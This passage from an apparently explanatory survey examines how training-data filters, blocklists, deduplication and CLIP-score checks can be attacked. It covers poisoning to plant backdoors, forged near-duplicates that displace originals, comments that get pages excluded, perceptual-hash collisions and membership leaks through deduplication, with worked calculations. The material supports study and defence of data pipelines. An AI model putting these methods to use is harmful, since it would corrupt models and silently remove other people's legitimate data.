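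Nelson and colleagues proposed an automatic check that measures how much each training message harms the filter and leaves out the most harmful ones. The check significantly reduced the damage from their dictionary attack. The pedal company's examples would probably pass such a check, because a rare phrase has almost no effect on the classifier's overall accuracy.

Combining two quality classifiers makes an attack harder only if a page must pass both, because the attacker then has to influence two reference corpora with different sources. If passing either is enough, the second classifier gives the attacker another corpus to target. GneissWeb uses DataComp-LM's classifier alongside its own, and the OLMo 2 team tested DataComp-LM's together with FineWeb-Edu's.

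Many attackers don't need to change the classifier, because DataComp-LM's classifier already scores much of Poison Fountain's text above its cutoff. Poisoning the reference corpus makes more sense for an attacker who wants to promote a whole subject, or whose text can't be rewritten to score well. The machine-optimised poison in *Winter Soldier* (2025) is an example of such text, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of it low quality.

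## Can filters be used to keep chosen content out of a corpus?

In an exclusion attack, the attacker causes a filter to wrongly flag someone else's page as junk or offensive text (a false positive), so that the page is left out of the training data. A company might do this to exclude a rival's product reviews. Poisoning a reference corpus, by contrast, is meant to make certain pages score well.

An outsider usually can't edit a page but can often comment on it. Whether a comment is enough to keep the page out of the corpus depends on how much text the filter removes when it finds a problem.

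### Dropping a line or dropping the page

Some of C4's rules delete a single line, such as one with fewer than three words. Albalak and colleagues list others that delete the whole page if it contains a curly bracket, the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum" or any word from the list of obscene terms. *IT5* (2022), which describes a set of Italian language models, adopted many of these rules but applied them to individual sentences, so the rest of the page stays.

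Suppose a stranger adds one comment to the bicycle post. The table shows what each set of rules would remove if the extractor kept the comment and IT5's rules also covered English.

| Comment | C4's rules remove | IT5's rules remove |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | The line | The sentence |
| A sentence with a listed word | The whole page | The sentence |
| "Lorem ipsum" | The whole page | The sentence |

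Even an inoffensive comment can get an entire post removed. C4's list includes the word "sex", so the filter would remove a post if a commenter asked whether a saddle suits either sex.

Other pipelines fall between these two. *Zyda* (2024), a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, drops a document only if listed words exceed a set share or number, so one comment would rarely be enough. *FLUX* removes individual boilerplate lines such as "Subscribe now", but then filters documents by the share of words removed this way. An attacker might exploit the second step by filling the comments with such lines.

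Bad comments can also lower a good post's quality score, because fastText averages over the whole page. For example, a 300-word post with average log-odds of −3 scores 0.047, just above OLMo 2's cutoff of 0.033. If somebody adds 100 words of comments that average −5, the page's average falls to −3.5 and its score to 0.029, so the filter removes it.

Only some pages are open to this attack. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. If extraction kept comments at the same rate as in their simulations, a commenter could get text into the extracted version of about 2.4% of pages. The share would be lower where moderators approve each comment first. They wanted their comments to pass the filters and did not test comments designed to fail them.

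### Legitimate text that filters already remove

Filters make many such mistakes without an attacker. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compared C4 with a version built without the word list. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed 7.6% of the documents, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, but those documents contained 21% of the tokens. On average, they were more than three times as long as the documents that stayed. This is to be expected, because a single listed word is enough to remove a document, and a long document has more chances to contain one.

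The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into clusters by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations, including pages about same-sex marriage.

They also used software to estimate which variety of English each document was in. The list removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English.

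These labels are unreliable, however. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to read C4 texts that the same software had labelled African American English. The readers found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts that the software had rated 50 to 60% likely to be African American English, and in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much genuine African American English the list removed. A separate program that looks for grammatical features of the dialect gives better evidence. Every feature it measured was rarer after the list had been applied.

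Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. But the texts for this comparison came from the same labelling software, so the result has the same weakness.

Different filters can have opposite biases. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured what share of mentions of people each of seven filters removed from Common Crawl text. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter that compared documents with WebText-style pages removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men.

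In a study for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two people judged 500 Common Crawl sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that pretraining filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the filters' usual error rate. In the larger set of sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

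Quality classifiers also favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and scored 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values, for example, was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score.

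An article's subject affected its score much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using words such as "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, which suggests that chatty comments could lower a page's score. But doubling an article's length added 9 points, so extra comments might just as easily raise it. The classifier also gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, so a low score doesn't indicate that a text is false.

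Filters that look for poison have false positives too. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that its filter removed 5 to 10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean mixture of several sources. The filter looks for unusual relationships between examples, which also occur in ordinary data. A builder who adds a filter like this to stop inclusion attacks may therefore make exclusion attacks easier.

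### Causing a false positive on purpose

Nobody has documented a deliberate exclusion attack on a released text corpus. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because corpus builders rarely publish what they removed. Most of the developers whose reports Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed do not release their filters in full. A missing page also looks the same whether an attacker caused its removal or it was removed by mistake.

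In the closest experiment, Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoned training data could make a safety filter reject a harmless picture of the attacker's choice. The filter is part of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, and checks each picture after the model produces it. It uses CLIP to convert the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, compares this with the embeddings of phrases that describe unsafe content, and blocks the picture if its embedding is too similar to any of them.

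The researchers chose ten harmless pictures. For each one, they selected 1,000 entries in LAION-400M with captions labeled unsafe in the dataset and images hosted on domains that anyone could buy. The domains would have cost less than $1,000 in total. In a local copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with the harmless picture and kept the captions. They then trained a CLIP model, which learned to associate the picture with unsafe text.

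With this model, the filter flagged 90% of the chosen pictures as unsafe. Each picture had required changes to only 0.00025% of the dataset.

The experiment did not remove anything from a training set, but a dataset filter that used a poisoned CLIP model in the same way would probably make the same mistake. It could then drop the chosen picture, such as a company's logo or a well-known news photograph, wherever it appeared. The altered embedding might also lower the picture's CLIP score with its real caption, which could get it excluded too. However, the attack would not affect a dataset's builder who kept using an older CLIP model instead of one trained on the poisoned data.

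Attackers can also provoke false positives in text classifiers. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests to chatbots. They found harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters that made it reject more than 97% of legitimate requests. This was a white-box attack, and the requests were at most about 3,000 characters long. If a builder used the same model to filter web pages, an attacker could fit such a string in a comment on a page. Nobody appears to have tested whether it would work on a long article.

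Removing one page from a corpus is much easier than removing a whole subject. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to survive filtering. To keep a widely reported fact out of a model, the attacker would have to remove nearly every page that mentions it, including pages without comments. Exclusion is therefore a greater danger to small sites, minority languages and specialist topics, where a few pages may hold most of the available text. Forged duplicates could remove pages that the attacker cannot comment on.

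### Blocklists and opt-outs

*Olmo 3* reports that its URL blocklist removed about 1% of the pool, or roughly 2.5 billion documents. The blocklist matched URLs against banned words and parts of words from the lists used by FineWeb and RefinedWeb. Matching parts of words can block innocent sites. For example, a list that banned "sex" as part of a word would block a cycling club with "essex" in its URL.

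An attacker might try to get a competitor's site onto a blocklist, perhaps by breaking into the site and posting adult content. Because corpus builders reuse each other's blocklists, one false entry could affect several corpora. An opt-out registry, where owners name works they don't want used for training, would have a similar weakness if it accepted requests without checking who owned the work. There appears to be no documented case of either attack.

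Some website owners want filters to remove their own pages. They usually refuse crawlers with a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site to avoid, but this works only if the crawlers cooperate. Carlini and colleagues note that the tools used to download image datasets ignore the file. If a dataset has integrity checks, an owner could instead re-save each picture with slightly different settings, so that it no longer matches the dataset's fingerprint of the original. Anyone who had already downloaded the original would still have it.

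An owner could also put a curly bracket or a word from C4's blocklist on every page and use the page's styling to hide it from readers. This should keep the pages out of a corpus built with C4's rules, but a builder who filters by sentence would remove only the hidden text. An owner who runs Iocaine has more control, because the crawlers it recognises never receive the real article.

In their work on pretraining poisoning, Zhang and colleagues suggest a way for owners to stop a chatbot from using their pages when it looks them up to answer a question. If the model had learned a backdoor that makes it produce gibberish when it reads a trigger, owners could put that trigger on their pages. This would not keep the pages out of a corpus, and somebody would first have to poison the model.

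### When filtering is a safety measure

Builders can also use filters to keep a model from learning dangerous skills. Both kinds of error are then more serious, because a false negative leaves hazardous text in the corpus and a false positive removes legitimate science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by filtering out biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

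The first stage of their filter flagged every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on hazardous topics. In the second stage, a trained classifier could read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the corpus. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, accepting more false positives in order to miss less hazardous text.

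This version removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training data and 9.36% from a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. When the researchers applied the classifier to the smaller set, the share removed fell to 4.96%, because the classifier labelled almost half of the flagged documents harmless.

The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, for example from a search tool.

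Removing more than 8% of the documents did not visibly lower scores on general tests, which gives builders a reason to tolerate many false positives. However, losing a few hundred pages on one specialist subject would hardly change those scores, so the tests would not reveal an exclusion attack. Under the strictest version, a comment containing two listed terms would be enough to remove an unrelated article. With the second stage in place, the comment would also have to mislead the classifier.

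The second stage cannot catch hazardous documents that the first stage misses. More than 91% of the main training documents contained fewer than two listed terms, so they would never have reached the classifier. Someone trying to get hazardous text into the corpus would therefore only have to avoid the listed terms, for example by using unusual names for the same organisms and methods. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter for ordinary web data, and we don't know how well it would work against text written to evade it.

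## Can duplicate removal be evaded or turned against other people's data?

Unlike most filters, which assess each document on its own, deduplication compares documents with one another, so a text that one person publishes can determine whether the pipeline keeps someone else's. An attacker can exploit this to remove or replace another person's work, or to find out whether a particular item is in the dataset. An attacker who only wants to plant poisoned documents has the simpler task of stopping the pipeline from treating them as copies.

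### How pipelines recognise copies

Exact deduplication computes a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that depends on every character, and treats documents with the same hash as copies, so a one-character difference is enough to evade it. *CMASS* (2026), which examines duplicates in the pretraining corpus ClimbMix, lists two large groups of copies that look the same to a reader. The texts in one group have an extra whitespace character, so exact deduplication would keep a text from each group. Adding an invisible character would have the same effect.

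Near-duplicate detection for text, usually done with MinHash, measures how much wording two documents share. For images, a tool can instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing each image, by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. By default, the open-source tool imagededup treats images as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.9.

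The pipeline then either keeps one copy or deletes them all. Keeping one preserves the content, but deleting them all is simpler to program. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, dataset builders have used both methods.

### How MinHash estimates similarity

FineWeb's pipeline cuts each document into overlapping sequences of five words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity *s* is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

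*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose the bicycle post has 300 words. It then contains 296 five-word sequences, if none repeats. Changing "anticlockwise" to "clockwise" alters the five sequences that include it. The true and false versions share 291 of their 301 distinct sequences, so *s* is about 0.97.

Calculating this for every pair would take far too long, because ten billion documents form about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs. MinHash uses a hash function to assign each sequence a random-looking number, and stores only the smallest number for each document. Each distinct sequence in two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two stored numbers match only if that sequence occurs in both documents, which happens with probability *s*.

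One number says little, so the pipeline repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into *b* bands of *r* numbers each. Two documents count as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one band agree. The probability of this follows in a few steps:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One number agrees | *s* |
| All *r* numbers in a band agree | *s<sup>r</sup>* |
| A band does not agree | 1 − *s<sup>r</sup>* |
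| None of the *b* bands agrees | (1 − *s<sup>r</sup>*)<sup>*b*</sup> |
| At least one band agrees | 1 − (1 − *s<sup>r</sup>*)<sup>*b*</sup> |

FineWeb splits 112 hash functions into 14 bands of 8. Two documents with a similarity of 0.5 match on all 8 hashes in a given band with probability 0.5<sup>8</sup>, or 1 in 256, and have about a 5% chance of matching on at least one of the 14 bands. RefinedWeb uses 450 bands of 20, the settings used in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021).

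| Similarity | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% |

The FineWeb column matches the probabilities in *The FineWeb Datasets*. FineWeb's deduplication targets documents that are at least 75% similar. RefinedWeb's 9,000 hash functions give a sharper cutoff, but FineWeb's builders decided it wasn't worth the extra computation and storage.

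Other pipelines use the bands only to find candidates. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web text, calculates the exact similarity of each candidate pair and treats those at 0.8 or above as duplicates.

Matches can also form chains. If *A* matches *B* and *B* matches *C*, FineWeb and RefinedWeb put all three documents in one cluster, even if *A* and *C* do not match. This matters when an attacker plants documents that each resemble the same target.

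### Rewording a text until it counts as new

An attacker who changes 20 evenly spaced words in a 300-word text alters 100 of its 296 five-word sequences. The two versions then share 196 of 396 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.49, and FineWeb's settings would match them only about 5% of the time. Replacing one word in fifteen is therefore usually enough to avoid a match, and a language model can do it automatically.

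Tools that generate new text for each page do not even need to reword anything. *Anti-AI in the Wild* counted how many of the pages that Common Crawl had captured from three such tools were distinct:

| Tool | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain, which generates faulty text and code | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, which generates endless nonsense | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's trap, which reuses a small set of pages | 179 | 55 |

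Removing exact copies would eliminate 124 of the 179 captures from the blogger's trap, where one page appeared under 13 addresses, but only 16 of the 525 captures from the other two tools. A dataset builder also can't search for Poison Fountain's output by fingerprint, because the service can send different text every time.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) compared identical and varied poison in attacks on a database that a model searches for pictures and text when it answers questions. In one version, all the poisoned images for a question were identical, so removing exact duplicates left only one of them and made the attack much less successful. In the other, each image was different and deduplication had no effect. This database was not a training corpus, but the comparison shows that exact deduplication can remove identical copies of poison and miss varied ones.

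Reworded copies can still teach a model much of the same wording. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) removed groups of news articles with a similarity of 0.8 or more from a dataset and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. It then ran a membership test on articles that were absent from the training data but had less similar relatives in it. The test was set to give 5% false alarms, but it wrongly identified as training data 92% of the articles whose closest relative had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99% of those whose closest relative had a similarity of 0.7 to 0.8. The fine-tuning caused strong memorisation, so the effect would probably be weaker in ordinary pretraining.

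A backdoor attacker needs even less repetition. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted shared only a short trigger, with different ordinary text before it and random tokens after it, so MinHash should not match them.

An attacker can sometimes get exact copies through too. Hugging Face, the company that built FineWeb, deduplicates each Common Crawl snapshot separately, so a page that stays online can enter the corpus once per snapshot. In a discussion on the company's platform, a user counted 324 million different texts among about 1.28 billion documents in FineWeb-Edu, an average of about four copies each. A poisoned page that survived in ten snapshots could appear ten times, although nobody has shown that ten copies are as effective as ten different poisoned documents.

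The builders made this choice after first deduplicating all 96 snapshots together, which removed as much as 90% of the oldest ones. In a snapshot from 2013, the remaining 10% had more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted text than the removed 90%, and a model trained on the remaining 10% performed worse. Deduplication across snapshots can increase the share of unusual junk, including generated poison, because good pages are often copied or crawled again, while a page of random keywords may resemble no other page.

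The search methods behind deduplication are also open to mathematical attack. MinHash with bands is a form of locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts items so that similar ones are likely to land in the same group. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024) proved in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* that an attacker can find an item that is close to a stored one but that the search fails to match with it. The attacker uses the answer to each query to choose the next one. If a normal query fails with probability δ, random guessing takes about 1/δ attempts, but the number of queries this attack needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

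The proof covers binary strings compared by the number of positions that differ, not MinHash, and it requires a stored item that is far from all the others. A corpus builder also doesn't normally answer an attacker's queries. For text, the attack is hardly necessary, since simple rewording avoids most matches.

### Making unrelated items match

In a collision attack, the attacker makes an item match another that it does not resemble. Dissimilar texts rarely match by accident. Under FineWeb's settings, two articles that share a tenth of their word sequences would match about once in seven million comparisons. An attacker who knew the exact hash functions might produce such matches more often, because a match depends on only eight of a document's sequences. But pipelines that then check the exact similarity would reject these matches.

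Images are more vulnerable because an attacker can use standard optimisation to move a picture's perceptual hash towards a chosen target. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint designed to stay almost the same when a picture changes slightly. One simple method, aHash, shrinks a picture to 16 by 16 grey pixels and records whether each is brighter than average, which gives 256 bits. Other methods run the picture through a neural network and turn the resulting embedding into bits. Optimisation works because small changes to the picture have gradual effects on these calculations.

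Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, altered pictures until their 256-bit hashes were identical to those of other pictures. They tested three simple hashes and six based on neural networks. When they knew the hashing method, they succeeded with 94.1 to 100% of pairs, depending on the hash. Unaltered pictures almost never had the same hash.

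The attacker does not always need to know the whole method. All three simple hashes start by shrinking the picture, so an attacker who knows how this step works can make the small version look like the target, as in the image-scaling attack. The hashes then match regardless of the later steps. However, pictures made to fool a simple hash rarely fooled one based on a neural network, and vice versa, so Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer recommend using both kinds together.

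NeuralHash, which Apple developed to recognise known images of child sexual abuse on users' devices, had the same weakness. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted NeuralHash's neural network from a Mac and built a substitute hash database from 20,580 pictures of dogs. They then tried to alter 10,000 other pictures to match hashes in this database, and succeeded with 90.81% of them. The changes were often hard to see, though some pictures had conspicuous patches of colour.

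For each picture, the researchers picked the dog picture whose hash was already the most similar, so this success rate does not mean that an attacker could make 91% of pictures match one chosen target. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer faced a harder task because they used pairs chosen in advance, but they still succeeded almost every time.

An attacker could use a hash collision to get a harmless picture removed from a dataset. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer describe a service that deletes any upload whose hash is in a bank of forbidden pictures. An attacker alters a picture that belongs in the bank so that it has the same hash as a harmless one. Once somebody adds the altered picture to the bank, the service deletes every uploaded copy of the harmless one. The same could happen in a training pipeline that compares images with a blocklist, or that deletes every copy of a duplicated image. Neither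 team tested a training dataset, but a builder who relied on a single public hash would be using the kind that both teams broke.

### Replacing an original with a forged copy

An attacker can replace a text without a collision, because a false version can be a genuine near-duplicate of the true one. The true and false versions of the bicycle post have a similarity of 0.97, so MinHash would almost certainly put them in the same cluster. If the pipeline keeps the false one, it removes the correct instructions as a duplicate.

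How hard it is for an attacker's copy to displace the original depends on the rule for choosing which copy to keep. FineWeb keeps a random document from each cluster. *Olmo 3* keeps the version with the latest crawl date, SomaliWeb keeps the longest, and Reflection ranks documents by source and quality, with fixed rules to break ties.

| Pipeline | Copy it keeps | What a forger would need |
|---|---|---|
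| FineWeb | A random one | Many forged copies in the same snapshot |
| Olmo 3 | The most recently crawled | One copy that the crawler fetches last |
| SomaliWeb | The longest | One copy with extra text |
| Reflection | The highest-ranked | A copy in a preferred source, or with a better quality score |

Choosing at random which duplicate to keep protects popular texts. If the bicycle post already has 41 copies, a single forged version has a 1 in 42 chance of being kept. A post with no other copies is much easier to displace, because nine forgeries would reduce the original's chance to 10%. But FineWeb could still keep the original from another snapshot.

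Under Olmo 3's rule, one forged version with a later crawl date could be kept in place of all 41 genuine copies. The original would be kept instead if the crawler returned to it afterwards. Olmo 3's developers also ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the data. If they assigned documents to these parts at random, a forgery would have a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same part as a particular original, so the forger would have to plant several dozen slightly different versions. Forgeries assigned to other parts could still enter the corpus alongside the original.

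Keeping the longest copy is easy to exploit. SomaliWeb compares three-word sequences, of which a 300-word article has 298. Someone could copy the article, append up to 74 words of their own, and still keep the similarity above 0.8, so the two versions would count as duplicates and the longer one would replace the original. The rule makes sense if nobody is cheating, because shorter copies are often incomplete.

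Reflection's rule looks the safest of these, as long as the preferred sources are hard to edit. But if two copies come from equally ranked sources, the rule would choose between them by quality score, which is weak evidence of which version is true.

A builder can also use the number of copies to decide how much weight a document gets. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a Portuguese corpus, keeps one document per cluster but gives documents from larger clusters more weight, so that they can appear more often in training. This weighting is based on the idea that people copy useful pages. An attacker could exploit it by publishing many near-copies of the same false text. The builders limit the weight of very large clusters, which tend to be spam, but an attacker could stay below that limit.

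No one appears to have published a demonstration of a forged copy displacing an original in a training corpus. The calculations above follow from the published rules and assume that both versions reach the deduplication step. A forgery that an earlier filter removes has no effect on the original.

Deleting text that overlaps with benchmark questions creates a related risk. Reflection removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the 13-token sequences in any test item. A 40-token question has 28 such sequences, so quoting 21 consecutive tokens from it would be enough. Because the rule ignores document length, a comment quoting part of a public benchmark question could in principle cause Reflection to remove a long article. This attack is inferred from the rule, and it would work only if the extractor kept the comment and Reflection checked for overlap with that benchmark.

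### Learning what a dataset contains

Deduplication can also reveal whether a private dataset contains a particular item, such as a patient's scan in a hospital's collection. The attacker must already have a copy of the item and be able to add data. In the attack by Debenedetti and colleagues, the attacker adds a copy of the item with the wrong label. This works almost perfectly if the pipeline deletes all copies of a duplicated item, because the planted copy then disappears only when the target is present.

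The attack is weaker if the pipeline keeps one of two exact copies, because the planted copy then survives half the time even when the target is present. Planting more exact copies doesn't help, because the pipeline reduces them to one whether the target is there or not.

Debenedetti and colleagues solved this problem for embedding-based deduplication with a "hub-and-spoke" pattern. They planted several pictures that all match the target, the hub, but do not match one another. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that α is the similarity at which the tool recognises duplicates. We can rotate the coordinates so that the target's embedding is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). The planted pictures then get these embeddings:

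*e*<sub>1</sub> = (α, √(1 − α²), 0, 0, …)

*e*<sub>2</sub> = (α, 0, √(1 − α²), 0, …)

*e*<sub>3</sub> = (α, 0, 0, √(1 − α²), …)

For embeddings of length 1, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Each planted picture therefore has a similarity of α to the target. Two planted pictures have only their first number in common, so their similarity is α². With α = 0.9, these values are 0.9 and 0.81, so the planted pictures count as duplicates of the target but not of one another.

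If the target is absent, all the planted pictures stay in the dataset. If the target is present, it connects them into one cluster, and the pipeline keeps only one picture from that cluster. The attacker can tell these cases apart by querying the model on every planted picture. The researchers made each picture with 1,000 optimisation steps that brought its embedding close to the desired values. They also added a checkerboard to a corner so that the model would learn the wrong labels more easily.

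The test of the attack used 250 pictures from CIFAR-10 and imagededup's default settings. Each model was trained on a random half of the collection plus the planted pictures. The table shows how many of the targets in the training data the attack identified when it wrongly reported only 0.01% of absent targets as present. The comparison column gives the best result from two earlier attacks, one of which also planted wrongly labelled pictures.

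| Deduplication | Pictures planted per target | New attack | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6.3% |
| Delete all copies | 1 | 98.0% | 79.3% |
| Exact copies, keep one | 1 | 40.9% | 31.8% |
| Near-duplicates, keep one | 8 | 90.4% | 2.9% |

Without deduplication, even the better of the earlier attacks found few of the targets, so most of the leak in the other rows comes from deduplication. When the tool also removes near-duplicates, keeping one copy protects much less than it seems to.

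The attacker need not know the threshold exactly. In theory, pictures made for a threshold of 0.9 work for any true threshold above 0.81 and up to 0.9. In the experiments, most of the planted pictures survived as intended when the guess was off by up to 2%. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of deduplication the builder uses can fall back on a single exact copy.

These success rates may not apply to models trained on huge web datasets. The CIFAR-10 models went through their small training set 100 times, which gave them many chances to memorise a wrong label. Large language models often train on most of their data only once or a few times.

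Debenedetti and colleagues also designed a version for text, which targets pipelines that delete any run of *k* tokens that occurs in more than one document. In one example, the attacker knows the wording of a medical form in the training data, except for a one-word diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker chooses a different pair of unusual phrases and writes texts that place overlapping pieces of the form, with that diagnosis filled in, between them. If the diagnosis is right, the pieces repeat the real form, so the pipeline deletes them and the two phrases end up next to each other. If it is wrong, the text between the phrases stays. The attacker can then identify the diagnosis by checking which pair, when joined, the trained model assigns the highest probability. The attack can therefore reveal part of a document's content as well as whether the document is in the dataset.

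Deduplication can break a mathematical privacy guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any result, roughly to a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. The usual training method guarantees this only for the data left after deduplication. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-duplicates of one picture, so the presence of that picture changed 256 training examples instead of one. Although the training method guaranteed an ε of 1, the ε for the whole system was at least 7.5, which raised the permitted factor from about 2.7 to at least 1,800.

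Other filters that compare examples can leak information in similar ways. In federated learning, several participants train a model together without sharing their data, and a defence called FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose contributions look too similar. Debenedetti and colleagues added a participant with data resembling a target participant's and checked whether the model learned from it. They could tell with 85% accuracy whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that didn't use this leak.

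*Curation Leaks* (2026) examines a case where a builder uses private examples to select training data from a public pool. The model trains only on public data, but the selection depends on the private examples and can reveal which ones the builder used. An attacker who sees the selection scores or the selected data can learn this by observation alone, while one who sees only the final model has to poison part of the public pool.

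Debenedetti and colleagues still advise builders to deduplicate. Models are much more likely to memorise repeated data, so leaving copies in creates a privacy risk even without an attacker. Differential privacy also depends on deduplication, because its protection weakens exponentially with the number of copies of an example. The case for deduplication is even stronger for a corpus of public web pages, because learning that a public page is in the corpus usually reveals little about anyone.

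## Can poisoned images pass a filter that checks them against their captions?

The filter that removes the most image-caption pairs from an image corpus compares each image with its own caption, whereas deduplication compares images with one another. This filter removes most poisoned images whose captions describe something else, but misses most whose captions fit the picture.

The filter uses CLIP, which contains two neural networks. One turns an image *x* into an embedding, *E*<sub>I</sub>(*x*), and the other turns a text *y* into an embedding of the same length, *E*<sub>T</sub>(*y*). CLIP's training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and pushes those of mismatched ones apart. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

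score(*x*, *y*) = *E*<sub>I</sub>(*x*) · *E*<sub>T</sub>(*y*) / ( ‖*E*<sub>I</sub>(*x*)‖ ‖*E*<sub>T</sub>(*y*)‖ )

*Who's in and who's out?* reports a threshold of 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B, slightly below LAION-400M's 0.3. DataComp's builders kept the top-scoring 30% of their pool, a cutoff of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. Anyone can download these versions, so an attacker can score an image-caption pair before publishing it.

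### A mislabelled picture and an altered one

This toy example uses invented values and embeddings of only five numbers. Three measure how strongly a picture or text relates to bicycles, cats and a certain logo. The other two cover everything else in the picture and everything else in the wording. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings.

| Item | Bicycle | Cat | Logo | Other visual | Other verbal |
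|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a bicycle | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Same photo with a small logo | 0.55 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Caption "a red bicycle" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Caption "a sleeping cat" | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Every embedding has length 1, so the score is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. The photo scores 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 with its proper caption and 0 with the cat caption. A filter with a threshold of 0.28 therefore drops the mislabelled pair. Adding the logo lowers the proper caption's score only to 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33, so the altered pair passes. The filter can't reject every picture that shows something its caption omits, because nearly all pictures do.

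### Poison with the wrong caption

The simplest poisoned pairs, often called dirty-label poison, join a picture to a caption about something else. *TraceGuard* ran a CLIP-score filter on 19 attacks, with settings that removed 4.6% of the clean pairs on average. The filter removed 36.5% of the poison on average, but the results for individual attacks varied enormously:

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Share removed |
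|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | A chosen picture with captions for another subject | 100% |
| Patch backdoor | Pictures with an added patch and captions for another subject | 97.4% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | Pictures with carefully written captions for another subject | 93.7% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Slightly altered pictures with a natural trigger word in the text | 9.1% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | Pictures of a chosen concept with a target phrase in the text | 7.9% |
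| Shadowcast | Plausible pairs that link one concept to another | 0.0% |

The results for another attack, BadCLIP, conflict. The filter caught 97.7% of its poisoned images in the main comparison but only 2% in a separate test with a similar false-alarm rate.

DataComp's filter drops 70% of its pool, so it is much stricter and would probably catch more poison. But the two percentages are hard to compare, because many of the test collections were already cleaner than raw web data. In four of the five attacks that *TraceGuard* examined closely, the poisoned pairs scored about as well as clean ones. In such cases, a filter that keeps 30% of the clean pairs should keep roughly 30% of the poison too. The attacker could compensate by planting about three times as many pairs, or by publishing only the ones that score well.

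*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses fluent, detailed captions that describe the wrong picture. The goal is for CLIP models trained on them to mistake a chosen picture for another class of object, such as a refrigerator. Copying existing captions about refrigerators works less well, because many mention unrelated things, such as a girl leaning on the door. Yao and colleagues therefore looked for captions whose background details also suit a refrigerator, such as a kitchen with cabinets. To judge the background, their program removes a few words from each caption to find the version that fits the photograph well but has little to do with refrigerators. A text generator then produces varied captions from the best ones.

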